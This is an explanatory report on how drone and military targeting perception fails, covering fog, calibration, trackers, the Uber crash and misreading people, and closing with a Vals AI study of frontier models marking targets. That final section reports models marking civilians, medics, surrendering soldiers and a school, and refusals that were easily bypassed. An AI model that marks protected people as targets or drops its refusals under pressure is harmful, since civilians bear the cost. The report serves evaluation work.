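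Performance also depends on viewpoint. Chen and colleagues' method works from medium and high altitude, but its performance dropped sharply on images from drones flying very low, which show the sides of vehicles as well as their roofs. An attack drone's camera captures both kinds of view as it descends. Chen and colleagues illustrate the drop with examples but don't give a rate.

Radar engineers have measured the effects of such changes separately for decades. Their standard example is MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA gathered in the 1990s. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's flight path into one detailed image. In the usual test, software has to identify which of ten vehicle types each image shows.

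Under "standard operating conditions", the test is nearly the same as the training. Most of the vehicles are the same individual machines, and the radar points down at 15 degrees instead of 17. Under "extended operating conditions", the testers change something substantial. They may point the radar down at 30 or 45 degrees, use a different example of the same vehicle type, turn the turret, or add fuel drums. Engineers report a separate score for each change, which shows where the software is weak.

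A neural network that Sizhe Chen and colleagues at Fudan University published in 2016 classified about 99 percent of vehicles correctly under standard conditions. At a radar depression angle of 30 degrees, it classified about 96 percent correctly, but with only four vehicle types to choose from. Even the extended tests used data from the same few sites, collected in dry weather with one radar.

The standard test also has a flaw, which is that the ground around a vehicle reveals its type. The MSTAR teams parked each type of vehicle in its own spot and imaged it there from both angles. Researchers have since cut the vehicles out of the images and trained software on the ground alone. It could still identify the missing vehicle far more often than the one time in ten expected from guessing.

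A simple calculation shows how this inflates a score. Suppose a program recognises 80 percent of vehicles by their shape and guesses the other 20 percent from the ground around them, correctly three times out of four. It will score 95 percent on the test. On new ground, even with the same vehicles and weather, its score will drop to about 80 percent, or lower if the new ground resembles the spot where a different vehicle was parked.

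### The story of the tanks

People often illustrate this flaw with a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network did perfectly on photographs that the researchers had held back for testing, but failed on new ones. Eventually somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

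The story of a neural network that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned an irrelevant clue in the photographs is probably untrue. The writer Gwern Branwen collected the published versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they disagree on basic facts, including whether the clue was the weather or the time of day. The earliest version he found in print dates from 1992, and he could not find a project or a report behind any of them. His best guess is that later tellers turned a question from the 1960s into an event. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin had heard a talk about early research on recognising tanks in photographs, and asked whether the pictures with and without tanks might differ in some irrelevant way, such as the light.

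The story is therefore no evidence that military systems fail this way. MSTAR is much better evidence, because anyone can download the images and repeat the experiment with the vehicles removed.

### What the remedies gain

The most direct remedy is to train on images from the conditions in which the system will be used. Maven's developers did this in Ukraine, but it is slow and expensive. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that a single algorithm needs perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images.

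Synthetic weather takes less work to produce, because a program can add it to images that already have labels. In the ten-level fog test, the largest gain was at the fifth level, where the score rose from 0.088 to 0.408. Mai and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, tested a system that combines camera and lidar. Artificial fog lowered its score by about 43 points, mixed training recovered about 27 of them, and its clear-weather score fell by 8 percent. The two results agree well for such different systems, though both tests used synthetic fog.

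Training on low-light images helped less. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their three detectors with images at the two milder low-light levels, then tested them at the darkest level, which they had left out of training. Recall on SARD rose from zero to between 0.06 and 0.19. Across the 24 other degraded conditions, one detector gained 0.04 on average and the other two lost 0.02 and 0.04, so a developer can't assume that training for darkness will leave performance in smoke unchanged.

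Chen and colleagues used unlabelled hazy images, which are much easier to obtain than labelled ones. A "teacher" copy of the detector labels the images, and a "student" copy learns from the labels that pass a confidence threshold. Their method adjusts the threshold for each type of vehicle so the student gets enough examples of rare types. On synthetic haze, a detector trained only on clear images scored an mAP@0.50 of 34.6, and their method raised the score to 66.9. The best of six other detectors that learned from human labels scored 65.0.

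Another approach is to clean up the image before it reaches the detector, without changing the detector itself. Pouladi and colleagues compared this image restoration with fog training. The table gives MOTA for one of their videos, with two sizes of detector. "Restored" means software removed the fog before detection.

| Detector and training images | Moderate fog | Moderate, restored | Thick fog | Thick, restored |
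| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| smaller, clear only | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| smaller, half foggy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| smaller, all foggy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| larger, clear only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| larger, half foggy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| larger, all foggy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Image restoration greatly improved detectors trained without foggy images. For detectors trained with them, it made little difference in moderate fog and sometimes lowered scores in thick fog, in the worst case from 0.58 to 0.11. Pouladi and colleagues suggest that restoration changes edges and textures, so a restored image resembles neither the clear nor the foggy images used in training. These results come from one video, which is too little to establish the size of the effects, but their detection tests on a separate set of images followed the same pattern.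 Training on foggy images improved detection more consistently than restoration did. Most of that improvement came from including any foggy images at all, and the exact proportion mattered less.

The experiment also favoured restoration, because the restoration software was trained on pairs of clear and foggy images made with the same fog program that produced the test images. It would not have this advantage in real fog.

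The remaining option is to combine several frames of video. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia judged each frame separately, so the boxes marking detected objects flickered on and off. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the algorithms. Software that combines frames can maintain a detection when an object is missed in some of them, or detect an object from evidence that would be too weak in any single frame.

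A detector that finds a vehicle in 30 percent of frames will find it at least once in ten frames 97 percent of the time, if the frames are independent. Weather undermines that assumption, as it does for combined sensors, because steady fog hides the same vehicle in all ten frames. False detections also add up, so the software has to require more than one detection before it reports a target. Pouladi and colleagues cite a test by van Lier and colleagues in which a detector that uses several frames improved results on small objects in real bad weather. They give no figure for the gain, so this remedy is hard to rank against the others, but it is one of the few tested outside a simulation.

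### Does synthetic weather predict real weather?

Nearly all the figures above come from clear images to which software added simulated weather. This lets researchers compare the same scene with and without fog while nothing else changes. But real fog moves, varies in density, and comes with wet surfaces and different light. Tests that include real images suggest that synthetic weather is better for revealing a weakness than for measuring it, and that remedies lose much of their benefit on real images.

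Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested one of their detectors on 300 real night-time drone photographs containing 759 people. It found two of them, close to its recall of zero on synthetically darkened images. Low-light training raised its recall on the synthetic images to 0.19, but it then found only four people in the real photographs, an increase that could easily be chance.

The agreement on the first result is weaker support than it looks, because the night photographs show lit city streets, while the detector was trained on staged rescues in open country. Some of the failure would probably have occurred in daylight too. Vinaykumar and Kamasani acknowledge this and propose running the detector on daytime pictures of similar streets, which would separate the effect of darkness from that of the city setting.

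Chen and colleagues' method scored 66.9 on synthetic haze but 37.7 when tested, without further training, on 600 real hazy drone images. The scores of four rival methods fell from between 64.0 and 65.8 to between 35.5 and 37.3. The real images show different places, so haze alone does not account for the drop. The published results do not include the real-haze score of the detector trained only on clear images, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 32-point gain carried over to real haze.

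Scores on synthetic haze were also a weak guide to choosing a method. The competing method that came last of the five on synthetic haze came third on the real images, and the one that came second fell to fourth. The real-haze scores were all within about two points of each other, so these changes in rank may mean little, but the winner's lead may also be too small to justify choosing it.

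## How does a perception error become an unexpected action?

A wrong label leads to action only if it passes the decision rule's checks on confidence and persistence. Designers add these checks partly to stop errors, but the checks rely on assumptions that can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

### Confidence and calibration

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time but confident that it was right 90 percent of the time, which he blamed on the training data.

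These are rounded figures from a talk, without a count of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the figures which change made the results worse.

What failed here, besides accuracy, was calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on finding people in infrared drone images, gives the requirement in plain terms: a confidence of 0.8 should mean a correct detection eight times out of ten. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort detections into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct detections in each bin, and average the gaps:

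ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, N is the total number of detections, acc_b is the share of detections in the bin that were correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. If every detection in the Air Force test had a confidence of about 0.9, the error would be |0.25 − 0.90|, or 0.65. An operator relying on those confidence scores would expect 10 mistakes in 100 detections, when there would actually be 75.

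Confidence does not always come apart from accuracy like this. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them on real images of fog, rain, snow and night. These are the results for three of them:

| Detector | ECE, clear | ECE, night | Loss of mAP at night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
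| YOLO11m | 0.02 | 0.01 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.26 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.58 | 63% |

YOLO11m stayed well calibrated while losing more than half its mean average precision (mAP). This offers limited reassurance because expected calibration error covers only the boxes a detector draws. YOLO11m found 57 percent of buses in clear weather and 17 percent at night, and the calculation excludes the buses it missed. DETR was badly calibrated even in clear weather, where its mAP was only 0.28, so poor training may explain its figures as much as darkness does.

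### Why scores stay high on unfamiliar images

A classifier computes a raw score z for each label it knows. It commonly turns these into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves no room for "none of these". With two labels, a lead of 2.2 in the raw score gives a confidence of 0.90, whatever the image shows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. The model may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars. Many detectors score each label separately, so they can give every label a low score, but they too have learned only to separate their targets from the backgrounds in the training images.

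Engineers have tried to add an alarm for unfamiliar input. Some methods raise the alarm when the label scores are low or close together. Others raise it when the network's features, the numbers it computes just before it chooses a label, are far from those of the training images.

Li and colleagues argue that both families of methods measure the wrong thing. Methods based on label scores miss confident errors, which are the dangerous ones, and flag familiar images that are merely ambiguous. Methods based on features fail if the network never learned the features that distinguish the new object. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A feature-based method rated a random dog as stranger than a random familiar image only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

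In another experiment, a simple classifier learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no system in the field would have. It still could not fully separate the two in the harder sets, so the features lacked the necessary information. Larger networks, groups of networks and training on sample outliers did not remove the problem.

Alarms that warn of unfamiliar conditions work reasonably well on some benchmarks, and one that goes off when the picture turns almost black is useful. But the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that conditions are familiar. An alarm may also go off unnecessarily, since a detector can still identify a tank correctly in unfamiliar light.

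A deployed system generally can't measure its own accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that unlabelled data and a detector's outputs are not usually enough to determine how well it is performing. Estimates based on them need an assumption, such as that the relationship between radar echoes and their correct labels has not changed, and a change in the surroundings can make that assumption false. Without such an assumption, somebody has to check a sample of detections against what was actually there, which is hard behind enemy lines.

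### Thresholds

The simplest decision rule acts on any detection above a set confidence. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive the best threshold from λ, the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one missed object. If a detection has probability p of being real, the expected loss is λp from dropping it and 1 − p from keeping it. The software should therefore keep the detection when p is at least 1/(1 + λ).

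A rescue team that would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should set the threshold at 0.1. If a weapon's designers consider one false target as bad as nine missed ones, λ is 1/9 and the threshold is 0.9. They then expect no more than one false target for every nine real ones. If the weapon had the Air Force program's accuracy of 25 percent, the same rule would produce three false targets for each real one, which is 27 times the ratio they had planned for.

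Taylor and colleagues also tested how well a fixed threshold works in bad conditions, aiming to miss no more than 20 percent of objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25 percent in fog, and with one set on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20 percent at night produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather also requires the system to identify the weather, and their camera-based software could not reliably recognise fog. The work is a preprint with some experiments still to come, but the results already show that changing the threshold helps little once the detector's scores no longer separate objects from background.

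### Requiring several frames to agree

Designers often require several detections in a row before the system acts, so that one bad frame can't trigger it. If a detector finds a target in 90 percent of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of five detections in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. At 60 percent per frame, the chance falls to 0.6⁵, or 8 percent, so a moderate loss of recall makes the system much less likely to act.

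Because the system gets more than one try, in practice the rule causes delay. The average wait for five detections in a row is about 7 frames at a 90 percent detection rate and 30 frames at 60 percent. At 30 frames per second, those waits last about a quarter of a second and a full second. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres during the longer wait.

The rule protects against false targets much less than the same arithmetic suggests, because successive frames show almost the same picture. Suppose a detector mistakes a particular rock for a tank in 10 percent of frames. If the errors were independent, five in a row would happen once in 100,000 attempts. But if the rock looks like a tank in one frame, it probably does in the next four. In the extreme case where the detector is either right in all five frames or wrong in all five, the chance of a false trigger is 10 percent,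 the same as with a single frame.

Errors can last for many consecutive frames. *Continuous Marine Tracking via Autonomous UAV Handoff* (2025) compared trackers for drones over water, and one tracker failed for 511 consecutive frames, which would be 17 seconds at 30 frames per second. If failures were independent, even a tracker that failed on 90 percent of frames would have less than a 1 in 10²³ chance of failing on all of any given 511 frames.

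### When the tracker follows the wrong object

A typical tracker predicts where the target will be in the next frame, searches around that spot, and picks the patch that best matches a stored picture of the target. It then updates the stored picture, because targets turn and the light changes. These updates can also make the tracker drift off the target. If a wall hides half of a truck, the new picture includes some of the wall, so the next match is biased slightly towards the wall.

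A jump happens faster than drift. While smoke or glare hides the truck, the tracker has only an old prediction of its position, and a truck moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres in two seconds. A similar truck near the predicted position may then be the best match. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) shows a widely used tracker, SAM2.1, making both kinds of error. It drifted to the wrong zebra when something partly hid the right one, and it jumped to a fish that swam in front of a similar fish. It also failed to find a bus again after losing sight of it completely.

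A tracker has more difficulty finding its target again after an occlusion when more similar objects are nearby. *EdgeDAM* (2026) tested a tracker on scenes with horses. With one or two horses, it recovered after every occlusion, but with three horses and the largest memory setting, it recovered after two out of three. These demonstrations don't establish an error rate, but they are consistent with *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), in which look-alikes sometimes led a drone tracker to an "incorrect but visually plausible localization".

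After a perception error, a machine's next action depends on a default that somebody programmed. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a small drone relied on a walking robot's camera for its position. When the camera lost sight of the drone, the drone relied on its motion sensors. After 4.0 seconds without a visual estimate, a safety switch would hand control to a separate tracking system, and after 4.5 seconds without any position data, the drone would make an emergency landing. A person walking between the robots caused 36 blockages longer than half a second, the longest lasting 2.78 seconds, and the camera found the drone again every time. Other machines have worse defaults. One of the systems compared in *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning* (2026) stopped when its target stayed hidden, and another kept moving but planned the wrong route.

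Attack drones commonly do the opposite by default and carry on. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, quoted by Kyiv Post, advertises a module that takes over when jamming cuts the radio link and guides the drone to strike "Alone. Without you." This is the manufacturer's claim, and The War Zone cautioned that the drones in earlier videos of this kind might only have been holding their course on autopilot.

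A timer like the one in *Borrowed Eyes* protects against a tracker that outputs nothing, but not against a jump, because the tracker still outputs a position in every frame, often with high confidence.

### The 2018 Uber crash

The best-documented case of a perception error turning into a fatal action involves a car. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The road was dry, street lamps lit it, and the car recorded no sensor fault. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

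| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
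| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but its software predicted her movement from the label it gave her. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the positions it had recorded and treated the object as new. As a result, it lost the record of her steady movement across the road several times in a few seconds.

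Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even that label might not have been enough. The software did not predict by default that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross. It could have predicted her path from her measured speed, but only if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally reported people crossing between junctions, so the situation was not very unusual.

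At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, it placed the object fully in the car's path, so that plan no longer worked. Avoiding a collision now required harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. At that limit, a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, and this car had about 22.

Uber had programmed the software to hold back the brakes for one second in such emergencies while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. This pause was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and it began without any warning to the operator. When it ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

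Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement. The Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the pause. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the car's sensors had supplied enough information and the later stages had failed to use it.

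### The human supervisor

Uber relied on a person behind the wheel to catch such errors. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

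The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for failing to plan for automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. It cites evidence from air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so human supervision can get worse as a system becomes more reliable. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

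Errors with high confidence scores make the supervisor's job even harder. An analyst with hundreds of detections to review will sensibly spend most of their time on those with low scores, so a wrong detection that scores 0.9 will be among those that get the least attention. To catch the error, the analyst needs other evidence, such as the raw video or a second sensor, and enough time to look at it.

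Armed forces may not allow that time. Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* cites reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. It also says the United States credits its targeting software with about 1,000 targets a day in Iran, or one every 86 seconds around the clock, although several teams working in parallel would each have longer. These figures indicate how fast people had to work, but not how many errors they missed. Some of these tools now include language models, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that current tests of such models do not adequately measure how people use them under stress.

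Some people trust such systems too little. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot who, during tests by the research agency DARPA, switched off an AI assistant before it could help. An operator who ignores the machine also misses its correct warnings, so general advice to be sceptical does not solve the problem.

Limiting the software to narrow tasks is more promising. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air Force official Cropsey argues that operators in narrow uses still know roughly what the results should look like and can question odd ones. This works for an analyst who knows the area and can see the video. It helps much less when the operator sees the target only as a box and a score on a screen, or must decide in seconds, as did the crews of the Patriot missile batteries that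 shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

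## Why do machines misread what people are doing?

A person's shape changes when they walk, kneel or carry a load, whereas a tank keeps its shape as it moves. Two people in the same pose may also be doing opposite things. Software that interprets human behaviour has to complete four tasks, each harder than the one before: find the person, recognise their posture or action, infer their role, and infer their intent.

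Suppose a drone films a man kneeling beside a road. To find him, the software only has to draw a box around the right pixels. To recognise the action, it has to choose between labels such as "kneeling", "digging" and "lying wounded". To tell whether he is a farmer, a soldier or a medic, it has to consider his clothes, his tools, the people with him and the place. The picture doesn't show whether he means to clear a ditch or bury a mine. Errors also carry forward from one task to the next. If the software got each of these four tasks right 90 percent of the time, given that it had got the earlier ones right, it would get all four right only 66 percent of the time, and 90 percent is a generous assumption for role and intention.

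### Finding a person: the Marines and the cardboard box

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a US Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a well-known failure at the easiest task, detecting people. DARPA wanted a robotic system that could warn a squad when people were approaching in a city. Engineers trained it by having a squad of Marines walk around in front of it for six days. On the seventh day, the Marines played a game against it. According to Business Insider, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected.

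Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells how eight Marines all evaded an AI camera. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and another held a fir tree in front of himself as he walked. The system had learned from people walking, so it probably relied on seeing an upright body and moving legs, and the Marines removed those clues.

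Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official. It doesn't include how often the system detected people who simply walked up to it, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. The Marines were also trying to fool the system, so the result reflects deception as much as brittleness. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what such systems could do by 2023.

People often change their outline for innocent reasons. They crawl under fire, carry mattresses on their heads, push carts and put children on their shoulders. Software that checks an area for civilians before a strike could miss any of these people.

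### Recognising a posture or an action from the air

Most of the difficulty at this stage comes from how small people and objects appear in the image. A drone flying at 100 m with an ordinary high-definition camera, pointed straight down with a 70-degree field of view, films a strip about 140 m wide. The image is 1,920 pixels across, so each pixel covers about 7 cm. A man's shoulders span six pixels and his forearm is about one pixel thick. A 90 cm rifle is 12 pixels long and less than one pixel wide, and a crutch or a hoe looks much the same. A zoom lens helps a great deal, but cheap attack drones often lack one.

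The steep angle also hides limbs. If the camera points 60 degrees below the horizontal, an arm held straight up appears half as long as it is. From directly overhead, it appears to have almost no length because the hand, elbow and shoulder nearly overlap in the image. Raised hands, the most widely understood sign of surrender, are therefore among the hardest gestures to see from above.

A moving drone also has little time to observe people. At 30 m the same camera sees about 42 m of ground, which a drone flying at 15 metres per second crosses in under three seconds. *ATRACT* (2026), a project to assess casualties with the help of drones, lists changing viewpoints, motion blur and obstructed views among the reasons actions remain difficult to recognise in drone video.

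One common method reduces each person to a stick figure. Pose-estimation software marks the joints in every frame, and a second network assigns an action to the resulting pattern. This removes the background, so the network can't learn to associate an action with the lawn where actors performed it. But recognising the action then depends on finding the joints correctly. In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) trained such software on several aerial datasets together. Person detection improved by an average of 6.8 points of mAP across four test sets, and pose estimation improved by 16.3 points on UAV-Human, a large public collection of drone videos. The size of the gain in pose estimation suggests that unsuitable training data, and not only the camera, had caused many of the earlier errors. The software needs about 20 milliseconds per image on a small onboard computer.

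UAV-Human, a collection of drone video, holds 67,428 clips of 155 actions, or about 435 clips per action, according to *Beyond the Horizon* (2025). *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) puts the number of people in them at only 119. When Tianjiao Li and colleagues released the collection in 2021, they tested networks on people who were absent from the training clips. Shift-GCN, a network that works from stick figures of people, named the right action about 38 percent of the time. The same design had scored about 91 percent on new people in a well-known collection of 60 actions filmed from the ground.

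The comparison exaggerates the effect of altitude, since 155 actions are harder to tell apart than 60 and the ground collection used depth cameras to find the joints. Newer networks have also improved on the 38 percent. But the volunteers in this test performed set actions for the camera, and real conduct in war is likely to be messier. Camera angle remains a separate research problem, and *UAV-OVO* (2026) is devoted to viewpoints missing from the training data.

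Liu and Szirányi reported a much higher figure in 2021 for a drone meant for rescue work, which recognised ten body gestures with 99.8 percent accuracy. Their software extracts an 18-joint skeleton from each frame and passes it to a small network with ten outputs, one for each gesture. The data came from six participants, according to *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws* (2026). *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) objects that images of the same participants were used for both training and testing.

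Video has perhaps 30 frames per second, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If developers pick a fifth of the frames at random for testing, 96 percent of the test frames will have at least one direct neighbour in the training set, and the network can score well by matching near-copies. The 99.8 percent may be a fair measure of how well the drone reads those six people, but it doesn't measure how well the drone would read someone new, such as a stranded hiker.

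Surrender is also hard to recognise because there are few real examples to learn from. Developers can film volunteers with their hands up, but people who really surrender are frightened and do it in varied ways. A soldier may crawl out of a trench with one hand raised, wave a shirt, lie face down, or walk towards a drone while looking up at it. A recogniser that has learned one staged version of the gesture may miss these, because, like the DARPA system after six days of walking Marines, it has learned from too narrow a set of examples.

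### Disability, mobility aids and dress

Pose software generally assumes a standard body. The 18-joint skeleton has two elbows, two wrists, two knees and two ankles, with no place for a prosthesis, a crutch or a wheel. Some gesture readers make the assumption explicit. The drone controller in *Pose2Drone* (2021) reads gestures from arm angles and requires both arms to be visible. This rule is reasonable for its intended purpose, which is to let a cooperative user control a drone while standing in its view. If a weapon used the same rule to recognise surrender, it would fail to recognise the surrender of a man who had lost an arm, had an arm in a sling or was holding a child.

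Unusual movement can mislead software as much as unusual shape. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre for inclusive design in Toronto, described in 2018 testing learning models for automated vehicles on footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and hit her. The developers said the software was immature and promised it would improve after training on more pictures of wheelchairs. When Treviranus tested the models again, they made the same error with greater confidence. She guessed that they had now learned how wheelchairs usually move, and her friend's moved the other way.

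This is one person's account, without a published test, but the mechanism she proposes is sound. More data make a model better at recognising typical cases, but may not help it interpret someone who moves in an unusual way, and may even make it worse at doing so.

Machines watching from the air may treat a person's equipment or gait as evidence of hostility. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues made this argument in a 2023 analysis of autonomous weapons and the rights of people with disabilities, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. In an aerial image at 7 cm per pixel, a crutch can resemble a rifle. A deaf person won't react to a shouted warning, and a blind person won't react to a light. Software that looks for people who behave differently from a crowd would pick out both. Wounded soldiers, whom the law also protects, share many of these traits because they limp, drag themselves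 along and lie in odd positions.

Clothing can also cause errors. A long robe or heavy poncho covers the knees and elbows, so the software has to estimate where the joints are, and a blanket around the shoulders can hide the arms altogether. If nearly everybody in the training clips wore trousers and a T-shirt, those estimates will be least accurate in places where people dress differently. It is not known how often any of these errors happen in practice. The concern is based on how the software works and on examples such as the wheelchair. Measuring the error rate would require aerial footage that includes enough disabled people and enough kinds of dress.

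### Inferring a role: the Vals AI study

To tell a fighter from a medic or a journalist, software needs clues that are small or come from the person's surroundings. A red-cross armband 10 cm wide covers one or two pixels in the overhead view described earlier, and the word "press" across a chest is invisible from directly above. The surroundings may be easier to see but can mislead, because a medic in a war zone is usually standing next to soldiers.

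General-purpose AI models can in principle use wider knowledge to interpret what people are doing, because they learn from huge collections of text and images and take instructions in ordinary language. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov (Vals AI, November 17, 2026), reports tests of 14 of these models from eight American and Chinese developers. Vals AI is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government.

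In the first of the study's three parts, Jaff and Ozerov built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They created almost 200 views of it, imitating those from attack drones, bombers and observation drones, and asked the models to mark targets. They used an image generator to make the views look realistic, and also used real drone footage of Ukraine from YouTube, the Albanian news site Albeu reports.

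In the drone scenes, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Albeu also mentions medics treating the wounded and journalists in visible press vests. The surrendering soldiers had put down their weapons and raised their hands, so the models made some of these errors even though the scene was built to show the relevant signs.

The second part was a long survey with an observation drone. A model reported whether people were visible in an image, and after each positive report the next image showed the same place following a simulated strike. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described what appeared to be a scene with casualties in its reasoning, then answered that a human was present. That answer was correct, but the form it had to fill in had room only for whether somebody was there. Even with better image recognition, the answer passed to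 the next stage would not have distinguished a soldier on his feet from a wounded one.

The third part used real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. (A US strike hit the school in February 2026.) The pictures dated from 2024 and 2025. A wall had separated the school from the complex for years, and one of the images showed a playground with children. Each model had 32 trials in the standard version of the task. Albeu gives these rates:

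| Model | Developer | Trials in which it marked the school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 41% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0% |

With 32 trials, the figure for Opus 5.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 51 to 82 percent, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek's model could easily be. The trials show that several models tend to mark this school, presumably because of its neighbour, but all the trials concern this one building, so they don't give a rate for schools in general.

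Refusals were uncommon and usually easy to get around. Once they were bypassed, OpenAI's models too marked the school in some trials, so their zeros are weak evidence that they perceive better.

The largest numbers in the press coverage call for the same caution. In the drone scenes, the share of trials in which a model marked at least one target ranged from 6 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 79 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On satellite images, the share rose from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 92 percent for Opus 5.5. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026) points out that this rise reflects how often the models marked any target, not how often the target was civilian. A model that correctly marked only armoured vehicles in every trial would score 100 percent.

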